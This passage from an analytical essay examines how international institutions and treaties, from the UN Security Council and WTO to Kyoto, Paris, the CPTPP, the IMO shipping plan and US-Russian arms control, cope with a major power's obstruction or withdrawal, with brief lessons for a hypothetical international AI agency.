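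If the Nationalists had no right to vote, the resolutions of 27 June and 7 July both fell one vote short of the required seven, while the resolution of 25 June still had eight. The argument about the Soviet absence would invalidate all three. The wording of the Charter also supports that argument, because Article 27(3) does not limit the requirement for concurring votes to permanent members who are present and voting.

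The Soviet reading, under which any permanent member could have halted the Council by staying away, conflicted with the Council's own practice. Since 1946 the Council had accepted that a permanent member could abstain without blocking a decision, and the UN's *Repertory*, its record of how UN bodies have applied the Charter, lists cases. In April 1946 the Council had also adopted a resolution on Iran while the Soviet delegate was staying away. Article 28 of the Charter requires every Council member to be represented at the UN's seat at all times so that the Council can function continuously, and a state that breaks this duty has a weak claim to benefit from the breach.

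The International Court of Justice dealt with abstention in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) on South Africa's presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the Security Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The judges rejected this argument because Council members had consistently accepted that voluntary abstention does not block a resolution. They noted that a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it.

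Strictly speaking, the opinion does not cover absence. An abstaining delegate is present and chooses not to object, whereas the Soviet Union objected strongly while absent. But the Court's point about the negative vote also applies to a delegate who could have attended. After the People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971, it often declined to take part in votes on peacekeeping, and the Council treated those resolutions as adopted too.

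### Why Moscow came back

The Council's presidency changes every month, and August 1950 was the Soviet Union's turn. According to Time, a Soviet official telephoned the Secretary-General's office to announce that Malik would take the chair. The Nationalists still held their seat, so the boycott had failed to achieve its declared aim.

Malik used the presidency to obstruct the Council. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting of 1 August records that the Council spent more than three hours mainly on his attempt to reopen the question of China's seat. During the boycott the Council had adopted seven resolutions, the last on 31 July, the day before he returned. It did not adopt another until 26 September. Malik held the presidency only in August, but he kept the veto and used it on 30 November against a draft resolution that called for Chinese forces to leave Korea.

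Stalin defended the boycott to Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak leader, who apparently had doubts about it. Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, listed four aims: to show solidarity with the new China, to expose the foolishness of American policy towards it, to make the Council's decisions illegal, and to give the United States room to make more foolish mistakes. He thought he had achieved all four, because the Americans were now fighting in Asia instead of building up their strength in Europe.

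Historians disagree about how far to believe Stalin. In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, a Wilson Center collection of commentaries, Kim finds that the letter reveals much about Stalin's goals in the war. Another commentary in the collection accepts that he may have seen opportunities in the war but questions whether events went largely as he wished. Stalin was writing two months after the invasion and had an obvious motive to present a mistake as a plan. Even if he did want the Americans in Korea, the boycott helped him only because he wanted the Council to act. A boycott is no use to a government that wants to stop the Council, and the Soviet Union never tried a long one again.

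### How the other members went around the veto

The United States and its allies sought a way around future vetoes. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and no veto, adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force after an act of aggression. In the UN's record of the debate, one supporter of the draft complained that the veto had already paralysed efforts to disarm and to control atomic energy.

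The members soon needed the new route through the Assembly. In January 1951 the Council took Korea off its agenda so that the Assembly could act, and the next day the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression. In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force for Suez.

However, the Assembly can only make recommendations. It can organise willing states but cannot compel a permanent member. In 1956, American financial pressure did much to make Britain and France withdraw from Egypt.

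### A power that stays and blocks

The WTO settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel of three decides the case, and either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats. Three members hear each appeal. The United States has blocked the selection of replacements since 2017, according to *The Multi-party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*. A single objection is enough because appointments need consensus. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020). The last member left in November 2020.

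This damages the first stage as well. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's head, says that such a case goes "into the void". The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that she also calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, and that there have been 55 new cases despite the paralysis.

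But governments are bringing far fewer cases. They had filed about 590 WTO disputes by the end of 2019, or roughly 24 a year since 1995. They have filed 55 in the nearly seven years since, or about 8 a year. The loss of appeals is probably one cause, though filings rise and fall for other reasons too.

A state that obstructs an institution from within can avoid the effect of its rulings, as Brazil's complaint against new American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent shows. The United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel in November 2026. WTO rules do not allow it to refuse a second, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Tarifaço* reports that the case has little chance of a practical result, because the United States could appeal a defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear it.

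At the same meeting, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The proposal was again rejected by the United States, which argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

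Some other members share parts of this complaint, but the blockade has not yet led to a bargain. Members missed their own 2024 deadline for repairing the system, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement on the substance since December 2024. A paper the United States circulated on the subject in 2023 contained no proposals. A state that leaves an organisation to force reform usually gives something up while it waits, but the United States already has what it most wants from the dispute, freedom from binding rulings against it. The other members also broadly want to keep decision by consensus, the rule that makes the blockade possible.

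### The interim appeals arrangement

In March 2020 the EU and 15 other WTO members announced a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It is based on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets the two sides of a case agree to arbitration (European Commission, *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective*, 2020). The participants promised one another in advance to use it for appeals. The United States has no veto over it because arbitration needs the consent of only the two sides, not the whole membership. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeals.

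Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. That count includes both the EU and each of its 27 states, so there are 35 separate parties. They include China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States, India, Indonesia or Argentina.

The arrangement covers a dispute only if both governments belong to it, so it protects less trade than the headline figure implies. If traders found partners at random, both governments would be participants in about 36 per cent of cases (0.604 × 0.604). The actual share depends on how much the participants trade with each other.

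By March 2026 the MPIA had decided two appeals. La Nación's *La Unión Europea lidera una iniciativa para sostener el sistema de comercio* describes one in 2022 between the EU and Colombia over duties on frozen fries, and one in 2025 between the EU and China over patent lawsuits. The number is small, but the second appeal decided a serious dispute between two of the world's largest traders. Okonjo-Iweala argues, in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, that the promise not to appeal into the void matters more than the number of appeals. This is plausible, because a government that cannot escape a ruling has more reason to settle or comply, but it is hard to check, because nobody can count the appeals that the promise prevented.

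The MPIA cannot bind a state that has not joined, so it does not help Brazil against the United States. Its participants call it temporary, but Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member.

### When a hostile member does less harm outside

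A hostile state does more harm by staying in an institution than by leaving it if its veto can block more of the work than its departure would make impossible. In June 1950 the Security Council was better able to act on Korea without the Soviet delegate, Malik, because a Soviet veto could have blocked everything it did there, and none of it required Soviet help.

The WTO is a closer call. If the United States left, the other members could probably fill the Appellate Body, provided none of them objected. But MPIA participants can already appeal disputes among themselves, which makes American obstruction easier to tolerate and an American exit less attractive. The gain from an exit would go mainly to members that have not joined the MPIA, while every member would lose its WTO rights in the American market and the United States would no longer take part in panels and committees.

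Both cases also depend on agreement among the remaining members. Seven of the ten states left in the Council supported the American command in Korea, the minimum required. If the People's Republic had held China's seat, as the Soviet Union wanted, it would almost certainly have vetoed the resolutions. The departure of one hostile veto holder therefore helps an institution little if another remains.

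An AI agency that appointed its inspectors by consensus would be vulnerable to the tactic the United States used at the WTO. A leading AI state could block every candidate and so stop inspections everywhere, including in rival states, while keeping its vote and its access to the agency's information. If that state left, the remaining members could appoint inspectors again, but only to inspect one another.

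The drafters could make obstruction harder by letting inspectors serve until their successors take office, or by letting a large majority of members fill vacancies after a deadline. Such rules would probably have kept the Appellate Body functioning, though a powerful state might refuse to join on those terms.

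## Agreements that carried on without the United States

The interim appeals arrangement works because its members can judge disputes among themselves without American help. Several larger agreements have survived the United States leaving or refusing to join for a similar reason. How much value each agreement kept depends largely on its coverage, the share of the regulated activity that takes place in states bound by the rules. A climate treaty that binds countries producing 60 per cent of the world's emissions has 60 per cent coverage.

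Suppose a treaty covers a share *c* of world emissions and its members cut their own emissions by *r*, but a fraction *l* of those cuts is offset because factories move to countries outside the treaty. World emissions then fall by *c* × *r* × (1 − *l*). With 90 per cent coverage, cuts of 20 per cent and a tenth lost to relocation, the fall is about 16 per cent. If a large emitter leaves and coverage drops to 60 per cent, the fall is about 11 per cent, or about 8 per cent if the loss to relocation rises to three tenths. The treaty loses up to half its effect, but a tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany does not emit still slows warming, whoever else belongs. An arms control treaty between two rivals loses its whole effect when one leaves, because neither will disarm while the other is free to arm.

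### Kyoto and the Russian decision

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to bring their combined greenhouse gas emissions below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. President Bush's administration rejected it in March 2001. The United States still attended the annual climate conferences but took no part in negotiations on the protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*.

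The refusal could have stopped the treaty from taking effect. According to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, at least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrial countries that together had produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997) lists the official shares as 36.1 per cent for the United States and 17.4 per cent for Russia.

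| Industrial countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions held by the rest |
|---|---|
| United States | 64 per cent |
| United States and Australia | 62 per cent |
| United States, Australia and Germany | 54 per cent |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53 per cent |
| United States, Australia and Russia | 44 per cent |

At first, no country could block the protocol alone, because the countries other than the United States had 64 per cent. After Australia also refused, Germany, Japan and Russia each had a large enough share to block it. Germany and Japan ratified in 2002, which left the decision to Russia.

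Russia used this position. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised at the same time to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005 with 128 parties. Under a threshold like Kyoto's, states know that they will not be bound while most of their competitors are free. But when a major power stays out, the threshold also lets the last large holdout demand concessions in return for ratifying.

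The protocol had survived, but its effect was small. It set no limits for developing countries, including China, and the countries it did limit now accounted for about 62 per cent of industrial countries' 1990 emissions. *Global Warming Treaty Set to Take Effect* (Hanley, 2005) reported that the protocol might remove only a tenth of a projected 30 per cent rise in world emissions between 1990 and 2010. On that estimate, emissions would still rise by about 27 per cent. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, arguing that a treaty without limits on the United States and China could not work.

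### The Pacific trade pact

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) had a stricter threshold. Twelve countries signed this trade agreement in February 2016, and together they made up 40 per cent of the world economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)*. If some of them failed to ratify within two years, the pact could enter into force only if at least six signatories with 85 per cent of the group's combined 2013 GDP had ratified it. Japan and the United States each had more than 15 per cent, so either could block the pact. The American share was roughly 60 per cent. When President Trump withdrew in January 2017, the other eleven were left with about 40 per cent, less than half of the required figure.

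Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* allowed any party to leave on six months' notice once the pact was in force, with the agreement continuing for the rest. If the United States had withdrawn after ratification, the pact would have survived. A high entry threshold makes an agreement most vulnerable to a major power before it takes effect.

The eleven remaining countries solved the problem by writing a new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). It incorporates most of the old text by reference but not the entry-into-force clause, as the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* notes. The new treaty needed only six ratifications to take effect, whatever the size of the economies. According to an explanatory note by the New Zealand Government (2018), the countries finished negotiating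 on 23 January 2018 and signed on 8 March. The treaty took effect that December.

The remaining members also suspended 22 items from the original agreement. According to MFAT's *CPTPP vs TPP*, a list by New Zealand's foreign ministry, members do not have to extend copyright from 50 to 70 years after an author's death, which New Zealand had expected to cost its consumers $55 million a year. They also avoided new obligations to protect medicines from generic competition, and companies lost the right to sue governments through the pact over investment contracts. The United States had sought many of these provisions. The other members had probably accepted them partly in return for access to the American market, so they withdrew some of their concessions when that access disappeared.

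The eleven remaining members suspended the provisions instead of deleting them, which left the United States a way to return. But every member would have to agree to revive them, so an American government could not simply rejoin on the terms it had negotiated.

The pact now covers much less of the world economy. Its twelve members, including Britain, which was added in 2024, account for a little over 15 per cent, according to the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand welcomes Costa Rica joining CPTPP* (2026). Other countries want to join because members still give one another tariff cuts that outsiders do not get. In November 2026 the members opened negotiations with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, as UA.News' *CPTPP begins accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* reports. Costa Rica, however, had finished its negotiations when its president shelved the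 agreement weeks before the planned signing, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan*.

### The Paris Agreement after two American exits

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in early 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month it also listed 66 international bodies it plans to leave, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026)). Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether that would need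 a new vote in the Senate.

The Paris Agreement also had a threshold for entering into force, 55 countries with 55 per cent of world emissions, but its members passed it in 2016 and it no longer matters. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. The United States produces roughly 11 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the remaining members still account for close to nine tenths of emissions.

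No other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement when IDDRI, a French policy institute, reviewed the January announcement. Delegates from 196 countries and the European Union attended the next climate conference, COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 president closes climate summit without deal, blames some countries*. Staying in requires little of a country, because each one chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. This helps explain both why the membership has held and why membership alone does little to reduce emissions.

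If countries fully carried out their current plans under the Paris Agreement, the world would warm by just over 2.5°C, compared with projections of more than 4°C before the agreement, according to a draft text at Antalya described in CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*. Nobody can enforce the plans, however, and the agreement does not account for all of the difference, since solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over the same decade.

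Funding is harder to maintain than membership. IDDRI estimates that the American exit could leave a gap of about 22 per cent in the budgets of the convention and the IPCC. Private donors can cover some of this gap and keep a secretariat open. In 2025, the businessman Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to pay the American share of the convention's budget. But a foundation cannot replace a large government's aid to poorer countries.

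The United States sent nobody to either of the last two climate conferences. At COP30 in 2025, the other countries agreed to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that a year later, in Antalya, they could not agree on a baseline for that promise or a way to track it. The talks ran almost 50 hours over and ended without an overarching agreement.

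The countries present caused this failure. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed stronger language on moving away from fossil fuels, while the EU, Britain and Japan resisted measurable commitments on finance, according to The New Indian Express's *COP-out*. The EU then rejected the draft for not mentioning fossil fuels. Its members argued that consensus did not justify a weak text (Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*).

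It is hard to say whether an American delegation would have helped. A delegation that shared the Trump administration's views would probably have sided with the oil producers. A more sympathetic one might have brokered a compromise or offered money, as earlier American governments sometimes did. The conference still adopted decisions on separate items, and more than 90 countries signed a voluntary pledge on electrification, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. The Paris Agreement still works as a forum, but the states that might have replaced American leadership disagree about what to do and who should pay.

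### Sanctions after leaving the Iran nuclear deal

The United States mostly left the other members of these climate and trade agreements alone, but it interfered with those of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Under that deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted close inspection in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other participants were Britain, France, Germany, the EU, Russia, China and the United States. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. All the others wanted to continue.

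The United States then restored its secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. A European bank that handled Iranian payments risked losing access to the dollar, and hardly any bank earned enough in Iran to take that risk. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project, and Iran's oil exports fell to a fraction of their earlier level.

European governments forbade their companies to comply with the American sanctions and, in 2019, set up a channel for trade with Iran. The channel completed its first transaction, a sale of medical goods, in March 2020. It achieved very little before closing in 2023 because the governments, though willing to lead, could not order private companies to lose money.

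Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for about a year after the United States left. It began to exceed them in the summer of 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67 per cent and close to weapons grade. The deal formally survived until 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used its procedure for restoring UN sanctions, but it had long since stopped restraining Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had accepted the limits in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States could take that relief away from outside the deal.

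### Pressure on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences when national courts fail to. Its founding treaty needed 60 ratifications from countries of any size, so it entered into force in 2002 even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A threshold based on military power would have prevented the treaty from taking effect without them.

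The United States has twice imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. In 2020 it sanctioned the chief prosecutor and one of her colleagues over an investigation in Afghanistan, and President Biden lifted those sanctions the following year. In 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned the next prosecutor and then several judges, largely over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions freeze any assets the officials hold in the United States and bar American companies from providing services to them. Banks and technology firms elsewhere often comply too, so a judge in The Hague can lose a credit card or an email account.

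The court has kept working. In March 2025, a month after the new sanctions began, the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to face charges of crimes against humanity. The court depends above all on its members to arrest suspects, and they can still do so under the sanctions. But the sanctions make the work slower and riskier for the court's staff, and some members have become less willing to cooperate. Hungary received Israel's prime minister in April 2025 instead of arresting him, and announced that it would leave the court.

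Sanctions did much more damage to the Iran deal than to the court. Iran kept to the deal's limits in exchange for trade, which sanctions could stop. The court's members do not expect material benefits in return for membership, so the United States has to gradually weaken the court itself.

### The shipping emissions plan

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. In April 2025 it was working on the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge large ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) explains how it would work. The plan sets two clean-fuel standards that become stricter every year. A ship that misses the higher standard pays a fixed fee into a fund, and one that misses the lower standard pays more. Ships that beat both earn credits to sell to the worst performers. The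 fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher shipping costs.

American diplomats walked out of the talks that month and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan, but 63 delegations still endorsed it. A US absence would barely have affected the plan's coverage, because US-flagged ships make up less than 1 per cent of the world fleet by tonnage.

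But the Americans returned before the formal vote on adoption in October and threatened supporters with visa restrictions, extra port fees and other retaliation. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Other opponents of the plan included Saudi Arabia, Russia and Liberia, while Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to break with the EU's position, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). The American threats cannot explain the whole result, but they may well have decided such a close vote.

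The United States has since opposed the plan from within the IMO, asking it in March 2026 to stop considering the framework altogether (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). Other governments refused, and the spring meeting kept the plan as the main negotiating text while leaving alternatives open (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). In November, most of the states that spoke at a working group still supported the plan's basic design, but the group could not agree on a text (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026).

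The December meeting dropped the planned vote, so members cannot adopt the plan before 2027. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reports that the rules would now take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and that governments were about to reopen the fuel targets they had agreed in 2025. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026), one possible compromise would weaken the targets until 2040 and tighten them afterwards. Members could still adopt the plan, but its supporters may have to give up part of it first, and it has not yet cut any emissions.

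### When an agreement can do without a major power

These agreements held up best where they were still useful without full participation. The Pacific pact's members gain from trade with one another, and the climate benefits from each country's cuts. It also helped if the remaining members did not feel threatened by what the absent state was free to do. American emissions harm everyone, but burning more coal would not protect Germany from them. Governments do worry, however, that their industries will lose business to American competitors, which limits how far they will cut emissions.

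Another member also has to take over leadership of the agreement. The EU did this for the Kyoto Protocol, and Japan led the effort to save the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Leading was easier in these cases because it mainly required diplomacy. Few governments volunteered when it required large sums of money, as with climate finance.

Outside coercion can undo this resilience. The Paris Agreement and the shipping plan both address climate change, and both faced the same American government at about the same time. No state followed the United States out of Paris, while the shipping plan stalled after the United States threatened its supporters. The comparison is imperfect, because the shipping plan would charge companies money, while Paris lets each country set its own target. The United States may also coerce others only when an agreement would burden it, in which case weak agreements survive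 partly because no one has a reason to attack them.

An AI agency would meet these conditions for only some of its tasks. Shared testing methods and accident reports would remain useful if a leading state left. Limits on the most advanced systems would lose much more of their value, since the remaining members would be restricting their own development while a rival moved ahead. The departed state could also threaten to cut off members' access to its chips, cloud services or models, much as the United States used the dollar against companies that traded with Iran.

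## Arms control treaties that depend on both sides staying

Arms control agreements between rivals are more fragile than climate or trade agreements because they rest on reciprocal obligations, which each party accepts only because a particular other party accepts obligations in return. The two sides' obligations can differ, as they did in the Iran nuclear deal.

Suppose each of two rivals loses 10 by giving up a weapon and gains 15 if the other gives it up. If both comply, each has a net gain of 5. If one leaves the treaty, the other loses 10 by staying and nothing by leaving, so it leaves too. Adding members does not change this, because the rival would still have its weapon even if thirty harmless states joined.

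A state can benefit from cheating while its rival complies, so arms control treaties usually include verification, such as inspections and data exchanges, to expose cheating early.

When one state breaches a multilateral treaty, the others usually still have to comply. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any of them suspend its obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule its drafters wrote with disarmament treaties in mind. A state that withdraws with proper notice has not breached the treaty, so the others need a different legal ground to stop complying, usually the treaty's own exit clause.

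The treaties below run roughly from the most to the least dependent on one rival.

| Treaty | In force from | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Left 13 June 2002 | Treaty ended with the American exit |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 | Left 2 August 2019 | Suspended February 2019 |
| New START | 2011 | Party until expiry on 5 February 2026 | Suspended February 2023 |
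| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1992 | Suspended December 2023 | Suspended December 2007, left November 2023 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 2002 | Left 22 November 2020 | Left 18 December 2021 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Never | Signed 1996, never ratified | Ratified 2000, revoked November 2023 |

### Treaties between two rivals

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles. Each side could protect two small areas, later only one. If either side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through, so restricting defences made it easier to agree on limits for offensive weapons. In December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted a defence against small attacks from states such as North Korea.

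The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have eliminated land-based long-range missiles with multiple warheads. The two countries had never implemented START II, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), and Russia had tied its ratification to the survival of the ABM Treaty. Arms control continued under another treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals, which Bush and Putin had signed three weeks before the American exit took effect, though it had less verification than earlier ones. Russia's main military response came much later, in 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

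The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It eliminated an entire category of missiles (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*). In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia immediately suspended its own obligations. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the American military tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed some. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

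New START, which lasted longest, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next* (2026). Each side could also inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, promising to keep to the limits but refusing inspections and data exchanges, according to the German Federal Government's annual arms control report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*. The United States then withheld its own data. For its last three years, the treaty still capped both arsenals, but each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other.

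New START expired without either the United States or Russia withdrawing from it. The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which they had used in 2021.

### What has limited the arsenals since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, though American officials did not confirm it. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that his country would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This is a reciprocal obligation without a treaty, and it lacks the inspections and mutual verification that Fayet, an analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *Nuclear treaty's expiry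 signals shift for world powers*, considers the most important part of New START.

Strategic nuclear weapons were also without a treaty-bound cap after the 1972 interim agreement on missiles expired in 1977, because the United States never ratified its successor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* nevertheless describes the current gap as the first since 1972. Both governments largely kept to the agreed limits after 1977, until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. Informal restraint can therefore last for years, although the two sides were negotiating a replacement for much of that time.

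The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. Xi did not repeat one of China's usual conditions, that the United States and Russia first make deep reductions. It is unclear whether this signals a change.

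For now, practical obstacles probably restrain both sides as much as Lavrov's promise does. Neither can build new missiles quickly, but each can add stored warheads to the missiles it has. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began adding warheads. Without inspectors to count the warheads on a missile, each government has more reason to assume that the other has added some.

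### Treaties between two blocs

A multilateral treaty can also depend on both sides staying if its members form two opposing camps. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, set equal ceilings for the two blocs on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Members destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved, and many of its former members joined NATO, so equal limits for two blocs made less and less sense. A revised treaty signed in 1999 would have replaced them with national limits, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

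Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007. The other parties kept exchanging data with Russia for four more years, hoping it would return, and continued to observe the treaty among themselves for another twelve. When Russia formally left in November 2023, NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it. This shows that allies can keep up a reciprocal treaty for years after their main rival has stopped complying. However, they had little reason to arm against one another, so continuing was easy and did not restrain any country that threatened them.

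Some routine inspections have continued since the suspension. Germany's suspension took effect in April 2024, but in 2025 its inspectors still visited military sites in Romania, Czechia, Britain and Norway under bilateral arrangements. The German government says the visits are meant to preserve its ability to verify. Trained inspectors would be ready if Russia ever agreed to new limits, but they are currently practising in allied countries rather than in Russia.

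The Open Skies Treaty is a clearer example of how a treaty can outlast its purpose. Each member may fly unarmed aircraft over the entire territory of any other member and photograph it. Crews from both the observing and the observed country are on board, and the images go to all the members taking part. This arrangement mattered most to states without good spy satellites.

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, citing Russian violations that included a ban on flights within 10 kilometres of the border with two occupied regions of Georgia, Janes reported. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the US exit ended Russia's flights over the United States, but Russia feared that America's allies would still photograph Russian territory and pass the images on. It demanded written promises that they would not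 share the images and that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum in December 2020, though they were willing to keep talking. Russia began to withdraw two weeks later.

The remaining 32 members kept the treaty. Almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and its ally Belarus, including more than half of Canada's. NATO countries had not flown over one another under the treaty because they had no need to. Graef warned that missions in Europe might lose their purpose once Russia was closed to them.

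German records for 2025 largely support his claim. Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights that year, eight of them over NATO members, two over Georgia and two over Bosnia and Herzegovina. On one of the Bosnia flights, in July, a Romanian aircraft covered 711.5 kilometres and took 600 images, mainly of military installations, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an 'Open Skies' Observation Flight* (2025).

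The Open Skies Treaty still has some use for its remaining members. The researcher Katarina Kertysova, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*, argued for continued flights over Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia, and for special missions like one over Ukraine in 2014. War has since ruled out the flights over Ukraine. Although 32 of the treaty's 34 members remain, none of them can use it to observe Russia, the country that worries most of them, so membership alone is a poor measure of its success.

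### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. China has signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification, saying it wanted to match the American position, but it remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

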